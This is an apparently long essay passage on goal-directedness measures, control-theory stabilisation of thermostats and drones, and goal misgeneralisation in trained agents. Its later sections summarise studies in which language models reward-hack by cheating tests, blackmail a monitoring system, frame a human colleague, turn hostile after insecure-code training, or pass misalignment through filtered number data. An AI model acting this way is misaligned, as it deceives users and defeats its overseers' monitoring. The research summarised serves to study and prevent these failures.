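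Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. The training signal came from either every token (a word or piece of a word) or a single random token per problem. They trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activations. On copies fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems, the classifier put the one-token models first, ten-token models next and those trained on every token last. This shows that the density of the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but not that models trained on one token per problem pursue a goal any more than the others do. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish the correct answers needed to check such a classifier.

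### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They begin with three cases meant to show problems with MEG.

In the first example, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. Every strategy, including wandering at random, is equally good, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But by MEG's own theorem every policy scores 0, which means that none is goal-directed towards the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score possible in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only because none of them is goal-directed towards it at all. An optimal policy earns the maximum score of 0.69 only if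 no other policy is optimal.

The missing cheese does raise a problem for MEG, but it is the opposite of the one they describe. A mouse sniffing in every corner for cheese that isn't there seems to be trying hard, like Taylor's squirrel digging for a stolen nut, yet its MEG score is 0. The examiner therefore has to include trials in which there is cheese to find.

Rajcic and Søgaard's second case replaces the mouse with a stone. They allow that the theorem may already cover this case, and it does. A stone with only one option can score at most log 1, which is 0, and if somebody credits it with choices that have no effect, it still scores 0.

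In the third example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The score is again 0, because all policies have the same average utility. They think the answer depends on how one draws the graph, since the mouse's choices might lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. The theorem as worded doesn't cover that case, because it requires that no arrow lead from the choice to the utility. But its proof uses only the fact that all policies have the same average utility, which is true however one draws the graph.

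Their other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that goes for cheese may want this particular cheese, any cheese or just something yellow. If all the cheese on offer is yellow, the three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An examiner can distinguish any two of these goals by changing what is on offer, but the list of possible goals is endless. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that each respond to the other's choice, which creates a loop in the graph, and MEG requires a graph without loops. Drawing each moment separately removes the loop, since a mouse can only react to what the other has already done. But the computation needed to work out what each mouse should expect of the other still grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

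Rajcic and Søgaard are just as doubtful about looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to suggest that networks don't encode goals directly, though they allow that the choice of classifier may explain the result. It probably does, at least in part. A network's weights determine everything it does, so anyone could identify its task by running it on both. The experiment shows that the information can be hard to extract from weights, and it doesn't bear directly on Xu and Rivera, who used activations.

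Rajcic and Søgaard's main philosophical argument is that Dennett's account allows several interpretations of a system to be right at once, each in its own context. On this view, a score describes how well a system fits a modelling framework and can't reveal an underlying property of the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how goal-directed systems would weigh human override, replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. That reply seems right but limited. Two people who agree on the variables, the utility function and the trials will both get 0.19 for the 80 per cent mouse, but they won't get a figure for how goal-directed the mouse is in general. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept the measures as practical tools if people stated the assumptions up front and used them only in suitable settings.

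### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point from goals to agency as a whole. They borrow the term "reference frame" from physics for four choices that an observer has to make before calling anything an agent:

- **Where the system ends.** Niels Bohr's example was a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
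- **What counts as the source of an action.** Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' own admission that the causal test depends on the chosen variables.
- **Which goals are meaningful.** A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **Which changes in behaviour count as adapting.** A fixed policy adapts if any change of output will do, and doesn't if only a change in the policy counts.

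On goals, Abel and colleagues cite a well-known result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. MEG handles this case by always giving a constant utility function a score of 0. But that relies on the principle that a goal has to predict behaviour better than chance, which Abel and colleagues would count as part of the frame. Orseau and colleagues' changeable triangle supports their view, as does the CliffWorld agent, which scored 18.9 or 35.4 depending on which utility functions the examiner considered.

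Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. In physics, two observers moving at different speeds disagree about how fast a train is going, but each can calculate the other's figure. There is not yet a general way to convert one observer's assessment of agency into another's, though MEG has two properties that are a start. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the MEG score, and replacing an outcome with the variables that account for its whole connection with the decision can't lower it.

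A practical question constrains the choice of frame, so they go too far in calling it arbitrary. To find out whether a robot will resist being unplugged, an operator has to draw the boundary around whatever loses power, include the state of the plug among the target variables, and run trials in which the robot can reach the plug.

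## Designing feedback that brings a system to a chosen state

The tests and measures so far apply to a system that already exists, but a designer starts from the target and has to find feedback that brings the system to it. Finding this feedback is easiest when the designer can write down exactly how the system changes from one step to the next.

Suppose it is 5°C outdoors and somebody wants a room at 20°C. At each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the outdoor one, and the heater adds 0.4 times the room's shortfall from 20°C. Engineers call the 0.4 the gain. The temperature T then follows the rule

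```
new T  =  T − 0.1(T − 5) + 0.4(20 − T)  =  0.5T + 8.5
```

Starting from 5°C, the room goes to 11, 14, 15.5 and 16.25°C and settles at 17°C, where it loses 1.2°C a step and the heater adds 0.4 times the 3°C shortfall, which is also 1.2°C. It can't stay at 20°C, because a room at 20°C loses 1.5°C a step and a heater that responds only to the shortfall gives no heat when there is none. The distance from 17°C halves at every step from any starting temperature, so the room passes every test of convergence even though it settles 3°C below the target.

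### A quantity that only falls

A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step until the system reaches the target. For this room, the distance from 17°C is a Lyapunov function. Because the number falls at every step, a designer can tell where every run will end without following the system from each starting state.

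A number can keep falling without approaching zero, as the sequence 5, 4.5, 4.25 and so on approaches 4. The room's distance from 17°C can't level off at 4, though, because the room would then have to come very close to 13 or 21°C, and from either of those the next step cuts the distance to 2. The same argument excludes every level except zero. It works for any Lyapunov function if the function and the system's rule are continuous and the system stays within a bounded region.

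The distance from the target has to fall at every state in the region, not just in the observed runs. In a room that starts at 5°C, the distance from a target of 20°C goes 15, 9, 6, 4.5, which looks like progress towards 20°C. But the distance stops falling at 17°C, and in a room at 18°C it rises, because the next temperature is 17.5°C.

Often a designer can check that the function falls at each step only in part of the state space. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give a short proof that such a check is enough to identify states in the basin. The threshold is the function's lowest value among the states outside the checked region that the system might reach from it in one step. Any state inside the region with a value below this threshold is in the basin, because the value falls at the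 next step and so the system can't move to one of those outside states. The same reasoning applies to every later step. States near the region's border may have higher values, and from those the system could leave the region even while the function is falling.

### Removing the error

One way to get the room to 20°C is to add a fixed 1.5° of heat at every step. This works only if the designer's numbers are right. If the walls lose a fifth of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead of a tenth, the room settles at 17.5°C.

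Integral control is more dependable. The controller keeps a running total of past shortfalls and adds 0.05 times that total to the heat. The total stops changing only when the shortfall is zero, so the system can settle only at 20°C. The total is then 30, which supplies the missing 1.5° a step. If the weather gets colder or the walls leak more, the total grows until the room is back at 20°C.

That the room can rest only at 20°C doesn't prove that it gets there. The state now consists of two numbers, the temperature and the total. From 5°C and a total of zero, the room passes 20°C at the seventh step, peaks at about 20.4 and comes back down, because the total rose above 30 on the way up and falls only while the room is too warm. The distance from 20°C is therefore not a Lyapunov function for this system. With x for the temperature minus 20 and s for the total minus 30, this is one:

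```
V  =  2x² − xs + 0.15s²
```

V falls by at least a quarter at every step, whatever the starting point. From the cold start it goes from 135 to 60.75 to 29.0, and it keeps falling while the temperature overshoots. For a linear rule like this one, standard algebra produces a function like V. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve* that no method for finding one works for nonlinear systems in general.

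Integral control removes only the error that the thermometer shows, so it can't help a thermostat mounted above a lamp.

### Too much force and too little

A designer might instead raise the gain. Without the running total, each step multiplies the room's distance from its resting temperature by 0.9 minus the gain. A gain of 1.5 gives a resting temperature of 19.1°C, which is closer to the target, but the room now overshoots that resting temperature at every step. At a gain of 1.9 the multiplier is −1 and the swings stay the same size. Above 1.9 they grow, provided the equipment can cool the room as well as heat it.

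| Controller | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.4 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 15.5 | 16.3 | settles at 17 |
| Gain 0.4 and running total | 5 | 11 | 14.8 | 17.1 | 18.5 | settles at 20 |
| Gain 2, with cooling | 5 | 35 | 2 | 38.3 | −1.6 | swings grow |
| Gain 0.4, at most 1° of heat a step | 5 | 6 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.4 | settles at 15 |

With a gain of 2, the room would stay at about 19.3°C if it were exactly there, but any deviation grows by a tenth at each step. If the heater can't cool, the same gain produces limited swings, with the room alternating between about 18.6 and 20.1°C. Too high a gain on the running total can also make the swings grow, which happens above 0.5 when the other gain is 0.4.

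The last row has the opposite problem. At 15°C the room loses 1° a step, which is all the heater can supply, so no control rule can warm it past 15°C. A running total makes matters worse through what engineers call windup. The total grows by 5 at every step the room spends at 15°C, so when the weather warms up, the heater stays on full until the total has run down, long after the room has passed 20°C.

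The weak heater can hold 20°C only if it is at least 10°C outdoors. In other systems, limited power restricts the starting states from which the controller can reach its target. Suppose a motor balances a rod upright on a pivot, and at full power it can just hold the rod at a lean of 30°. The motor can bring the rod upright from rest at 29°, but from rest at 31° the rod falls whatever the controller does, unless there is room to swing it all the way round. Every motor and heater has a maximum output, so a proof of convergence from every starting state usually doesn't apply to a machine that can be built.

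### A machine that rewired itself

All of this assumed that the designer knew the room's rule. In 1948 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could find its own stable arrangement. Each of its four connected units had a pivoted magnet that currents from the units could deflect. When a magnet moved too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's connections to another setting from a random list. The switching continued until the wiring kept all four magnets in range. Ashby called such a system ultrastable because one feedback loop corrects its variables and a slower one changes the first loop when it fails.

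The heated room could work in the same way. Suppose the controller has no running total and draws a new gain at random between −3 and 3 whenever the room has spent a long time outside 18 to 22°C. Any gain between 0.65 and 1.9 keeps the room in range and ends the search. About a fifth of the possible gains do this, so the search typically takes around five draws. If somebody swaps the wires so that heating and cooling are reversed, as in Levine's thermostat example, the room leaves the range and the controller draws again until it gets a gain between −1.9 and −0.65. The homeostat fits Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent better than the thermostat does, because it changes its policy when its actions have different effects.

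Random search gets slow as systems grow. If 20 variables each have an even chance of being in range under a random wiring, independently of the others, the search needs about a million wirings on average. The search also has to fail repeatedly before it succeeds, which is acceptable in the homeostat, where the moving parts are magnets, but not in an aircraft. The homeostat needs no equations for its surroundings, but someone still has to choose the variables and the range in which they should stay.

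### Does a regulator need a model?

Ashby's homeostat doesn't seem to contain a description of anything, yet he later co-wrote the best-known argument that good regulators are models. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure.

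In their set-up, the outcome depends on the system's state and the regulator's action, and a regulator is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. If the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes, it could do better by always taking the action that leads to the more common outcome. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds needless complexity. So the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state, and this mapping from states to actions is the "model".

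*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) notes that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, not every good one. "Good" also means only that the outcome has low entropy, so a room that is always at 17°C, with an entropy of zero, counts as just as well regulated as one that is always at 20°C. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The 2025 replacement theorem applies to every good regulator, but the model may be trivial, and it depends on how an observer views the system, not on the system alone.

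The internal model principle is more useful to a designer. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states, roughly, that a system that cancels every disturbance in some class must contain a part that can generate all of them. In the heated room, that part is the running total. The total keeps its value when the shortfall is zero, so it can hold the heater at any constant output, which is what a constant outdoor temperature requires.

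The principle also implies that integral control leaves an error when the disturbance keeps changing. If the outdoor temperature drops by 1° at every step, the room needs steadily more heat, but the total grows steadily only if the room stays too cold by a constant amount. The room settles at 2° too cold for as long as the drop continues. A second total, which adds up the values of the first, removes this error if the designer chooses its gain well. To cancel a daily cycle of warm and cold, the controller needs a part that oscillates once a day.

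The principle needs an extra condition, because a system whose output is always zero cancels every disturbance without containing a model of any. When Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the classic version for linear systems in the 1970s, they added the condition that regulation must survive small changes in the system. The fixed 1.5° of extra heat fails this condition once the walls leak more heat than expected. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for linear systems, but warns that it may be too strong when the controller only has to reject disturbances. Nonlinear versions are less well justified. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes one assumption of a later version by Hepburn and Wonham as "rather difficult to motivate".

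### Neural controllers with verified basins

For a nonlinear machine such as a drone, researchers now often train one neural network as the controller and another as its Lyapunov function. The training program samples states and penalises the networks wherever the function fails to fall. It also searches for the worst failures and trains on those. A separate program then has to rule out failures at all the states between the samples. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version, the controller first learns to imitate a standard linear controller, because training that starts from random networks often fails.

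They tested six kinds of function on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle following a circular path. Each system has two state variables, and the controllers have 177 parameters. For the best kind of function on the pendulum, the average certified area was 132. They then checked successive rings around the original region without retraining, and the area rose to 821, so the first certificate had missed most of the basin. For the vehicle, a plain quadratic function had more than twice the certified area of the best neural network.

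The bottleneck is checking a candidate function, which Yarbrough and colleagues proved is co-NP-complete for networks made of flat pieces. A single bad state refutes a candidate, but every known method of confirming a good one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Their program examines each flat piece separately. It took 53 minutes for a two-joint robot arm whose controller has four layers of 64 neurons, and the check covered only angles within 22.5° of the target. It took 77 seconds for an epidemic model with ten variables, but that model has no controller.

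*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows how the guarantee weakens as systems grow. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four variables, the formal check took 21 hours. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six, a 58-hour check proved only that the drone stays inside a certain set of states once it is there. For a full drone with twelve variables, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but longer searches often still found states where the Lyapunov function failed to fall. The drone wouldn't necessarily crash from those states, but this function can't prove that it won't.

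In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) got further by proving instead that any two trajectories approach each other, just as two heated rooms at 5 and 25°C halve the difference in their temperatures at every step. For a drone with ten variables, training and verification together took 11 minutes, partly because a theorem about matrices reduced the number of cases in each check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024. But the guarantee holds only while the drone stays inside the verified region. They didn't prove that it does, and in simulation some trajectories left the region and came back. The researchers also left limits on the motors' power to future work.

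| Work | System | Variables | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | pendulum; path-following vehicle | 2 | a basin, except very close to the target |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | robot arm | 4 | a falling function throughout a small box |
| Li and colleagues | pole on a cart | 4 | a basin that leads to a small set around the target |
| Li and colleagues | drone in a plane | 6 | staying inside a set |
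| Harapanahalli and colleagues | drone | 10 | trajectories approaching each other inside a region |
| Li and colleagues | drone | 12 | sampled trajectories only |

Some papers report results for much larger systems, but on easier problems. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables, but it proves that the network avoids unsafe states, not that it converges. The method also requires a system in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one. *SCORE* (2026) reaches 500 variables with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof, and its test system is linear, so a routine calculation would answer the same question. Even the results on small systems may make the methods look more capable than they are, since *LLM2Cert* (2026) reports that researchers chose the standard test cases to suit what the solvers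 could handle.

Most of these proofs also assume that nothing disturbs the machine after the start. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) requires the function to decrease under every disturbance up to a stated size, which makes training and checking much harder.

### Without equations or a target

A designer who doesn't know the dynamics can sometimes learn them. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) derives a controller from measurements of a three-variable system, an iron ball held up by a magnet, and formally verifies that the ball converges to the chosen height. The scope of a proof depends on how the designer obtained the dynamics. One task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate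 them. A proof about that network applies to the real drone only if somebody also bounds the difference between the two.

It isn't clear which variables would describe the state of an assistant built on a language model. Its next state depends on the conversation, on the files and programs it can change, and on what people do in response. Nobody has a rule for how all this changes, so nobody can check that a quantity falls at every step. Testers can still sample runs, but these give weaker evidence than the million drone flights, because the drone researchers knew which states they were sampling from.

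Designers face a worse problem when they can't write down the target. The iron ball's designers could specify a height, and even the homeostat had a range for its magnets. A Lyapunov function has to be zero at the target, and integral control has to add up measured errors. Designers can't use either method for "benefit to users" until somebody replaces it with a number, as the content recommender's makers did with time on the platform. Designers of such systems therefore usually convey the target through examples and rewards, and training determines what the system converges on.

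## Making training produce the intended target

Training involves two convergences. In the first, a training program adjusts a network's parameters until its score on the training examples stops improving and the policy settles. In the second, the policy acts and steers the world towards some outcome. The first convergence can succeed while the second leads to the wrong outcome, much as the heated room settled reliably at 17°C when somebody wanted 20°C.

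Kralisch, teahorse and colleagues (2023), in *Positive Attractors*, describe the first convergence as movement through the space of possible algorithms, which may contain several attractors. They would like designers to aim for basins with known safety properties, but they have no tested way to do this. Two policies can earn the same score on every training example and still behave differently on other inputs. Training selects between policies only by their scores, so which of the two it finds depends on which one the network learns more easily.

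### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

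Counting coins partly hides this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal. They distinguish it from incompetence with Orseau and colleagues' test, which estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. In a small grid world, that probability was 0.9999 for a policy that headed for the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

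It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, though the reward had never favoured colour over shape. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests, learned to collect keys because keys had been scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

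When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Variation helped more slowly in a maze where the cheese had always been in one corner. The agent relied on location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. Nobody has a rule for how much variation is enough.

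### Narrow training in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 questions with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the questions right. Without the biased training, it chose A 26 per cent of the time and got 82 per cent right. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model has 8 billion parameters, more than the smaller of these two Qwen models.

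Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. A language model acting as judge found this in 66 per cent of Qwen2.5 3B's answers, but a simple check of the final number found it in only 19 per cent, so the exact rate is uncertain. The preference for A also spread to subjects outside the training. On a small general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time instead of 27 per cent. Another 200 steps of training with shuffled answers corrected some models, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions.

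Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which I think stretches the term. "Always choose A" is a simple mechanical rule, so Orseau and colleagues' test would probably classify the model as a device. The experiment does show that training can produce the wrong policy even when the reward is correct on every training example.

Training on a narrow task can also change seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about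 50 per cent.

This didn't happen when the training answers contained secure code, or when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content. They describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed", so the training seems to have changed how the model behaves broadly without giving it one new target.

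The cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules, looking for a policy that had learned the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, but found no strong example. We would expect this if harmful policies occupy most of the basin that such training leads to, though other schedules might still avoid them.

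Inspecting the training data isn't a reliable safeguard either. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned.

In these experiments the training data taught the flaw directly, whereas in reward hacking a model discovers that cheating is rewarded. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described some ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any tests ran. They scored the trained models from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misconduct, including deceiving users and using blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The five runs that learned to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36,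 clearly higher than runs that didn't. They also tested inoculation prompting, in which the prompt during training said that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models still cheated, but their scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to.

Other models have reacted less strongly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models in a similar way at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the cheats, the average misalignment rates in the worst runs were between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent. The highest average in any run was 14.8 per cent, but an average over several tests can hide an alarming result on one of them. In that run, the model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 71 per cent of trials of one scenario.

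### Situations that separate the targets

The most direct remedy is to train in situations where the intended target and rival goals require different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training may produce the wrong goal if the environment is ambiguous between goals. The designer therefore has to find situations that remove the ambiguity, preferably without having to anticipate every rival goal.

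Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose using an adversary to find the rare situations where pursuing the wrong goal scores badly. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that looks for cheese averages 1. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce the mouse that always goes to the corner, which would score close to 0 if the cheese were always elsewhere.

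The alternative is to minimise regret, the difference between a policy's score and the best achievable score in the same maze. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes with the most regret. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps training it on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the mouse can see the whole maze and training gets within 0.01 of the best possible result against a perfect adversary, the mouse's average regret is at most 0.01 for any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than standard training, but still misgeneralised sometimes.

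The guarantee covers only mazes that the adversary can build, and the reward must be correct in all of them. The second condition is harder to meet when designing an assistant. An adversary that looks for unusual situations will also find those where the reward is wrong, and training will then teach the model to exploit the errors. Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests are an example.

### Replacing the goal directly

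John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 to "retarget the search" instead of relying on training to instil the right goal. The proposal assumes that a capable network contains a general search process that takes a target as its input, and that the network also represents the target its designers intend, such as what the user wants. Researchers would locate the search process and this representation inside the network, then use the representation as the search process's input. The goal would then be in one identifiable place.

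If this worked, a designer could retarget a trained network, as they can the square-root program because they can read it. They would also no longer need training examples that rule out every rival goal. Richens and Everitt's result that one causal model can serve different goals is some evidence that such retargeting is possible.

The main objection is that the network may have no such input. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's critic, the part that predicts reward, gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. When they made the wall permeable, the actor, which chooses the moves, went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who found and edited the critic's preference would have missed what was steering the agent.

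An edit can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. Jose and Stastny tried to change what Llama associates with cheating by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then described cheating favourably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. The technique did work for a new association: after training on documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat judged actions this way more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that the method can add an association more easily than override one, but they tested only one model and one training environment.

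That experiment shows that asking a model about its new goal is a poor way to check whether the replacement worked. It doesn't refute Wentworth's proposal, because it changed the training data instead of connecting a concept to a search process. Even if the replacement succeeds, the network's concept of "what the user wants" may be slightly wrong, and a powerful search will exploit the error.

### When optimising harder makes things worse

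The last problem is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

The content recommender whose makers measured time on the platform can show how this happens. Suppose its editors have drawn up 100 programmes of videos over the years, with these invented figures for each user:

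| Number of programmes | Minutes on the platform | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 5 |
| 30 | 28 | 8 |
| 20 | 32 | 9 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 |
| 1 | 60 | −40 |

For most of these programmes, more minutes go with more benefit, so time looks like a sensible measure. The last programme keeps people watching by making them angry. Now suppose the recommender picks at random from the programmes with the most minutes, and its makers keep narrowing the choice:

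| Picks from | Average minutes | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 28.2 | 6.5 |
| the top 50 | 31.7 | 7.4 |
| the top 10 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| the top 1 | 60 | −40 |

Optimising for a measured score helps up to a point, after which further optimisation does harm. The score keeps rising throughout, so someone tracking only the score wouldn't notice when the harm begins.

This failure differs from the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a misspecified reward still earns a high reward, whereas a system that misgeneralises earns a low one in the new situation. More varied training can teach an agent to go for the coin, but it can't correct a recommender that is rewarded for minutes of use. Its makers need a better measure, or a system that doesn't fully maximise the one they have.

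### Aiming for enough

The second table also shows the behaviour of a quantiliser, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed when she was a researcher at MIRI. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the editors' past choices, ranks the actions by the measure, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was. With q at one tenth, the quantiliser has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the angry programme, whereas a maximiser picks it every time.

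That bound is only useful if the starting distribution is very safe. A one-in-ten chance is still far too high for a serious harm. Over ten independent picks, the chance of at least one angry programme is about 65 per cent. A quantiliser also can't find a good plan that nobody would have tried. A smaller q gives better results on the measure but less safety, and the right value depends on how bad the worst actions are, which the designer may not know.

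SatisfIA, a research project, instead studies agents that don't maximise. Its simplest agents aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a set number, called the aspiration. An agent required to reach "at least" that number could still maximise. In the project's example, an agent whose goal is to get apples can walk to a market, take a bus that gets there in time on two days out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

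If the aspiration is 5 apples, the agent can walk, then buy six with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3, since 6 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 5. In general, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve after each action. It then either takes an action that is exactly right or chooses randomly between one that would give it too little and one that would give it too much, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the aspiration. After each step it adjusts the aspiration to the new situation. The project proves that this reaches any aspiration between the lowest and highest achievable totals, if the agent's model of the world is correct.

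The right average doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. With an aspiration of 1 apple, the agent could average one apple by choosing at random between staying at home and taking the bus to buy three, but it would never come home with exactly one. In the project's more alarming example, an agent told to restore the average global temperature randomises between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The recommender could likewise reach an average of 32 minutes by mixing the 24-minute programmes with the angry one, which would give an average benefit of −5.

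Hitting an average is therefore only the first requirement. Usually only one or a few policies maximise a quantity, but many reach an intermediate value, so the designer can choose among them for safety. SatisfIA proposes criteria such as keeping the results predictable or changing the surroundings as little as possible, and it also allows the aspiration to be a range. I think this freedom is the best argument for the approach, but safety then depends on the extra criteria, and the project calls the ones in its introduction toy examples.

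The project also requires people to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the learned model of the world, which rules out a single large network that learns its own policy. If a designer trains a network in the usual way and rewards 32 minutes instead of 60, the network may still learn some other goal that happens to produce 32 minutes in training.

### Will a capable system have one fixed goal?

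Talking about "the" target assumes that training gives a system a single target. Some researchers expect this to become more accurate as systems become more capable. An agent with circular preferences can pay for a series of trades and end up with what it started with, so training for success over long tasks should tend to remove such inconsistencies. An agent that meets all the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has, in effect, one utility function. Kralisch and colleagues add that training for coherence might lead systems to examine their own behaviour, which could make them more coherent.

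The theorem doesn't show that capable systems must satisfy its conditions. SatisfIA's agent prefers a gamble between three and six apples to having either number for certain. An agent that maximises expected utility over apples wouldn't do that, because a gamble's expected utility lies between the utilities of its outcomes. Yet SatisfIA's agent plans competently and does what its designers asked. Even a system with a single utility function can appear to change goals. If the function rewards carrying out the latest instruction, the system will pursue something different whenever the instruction changes.

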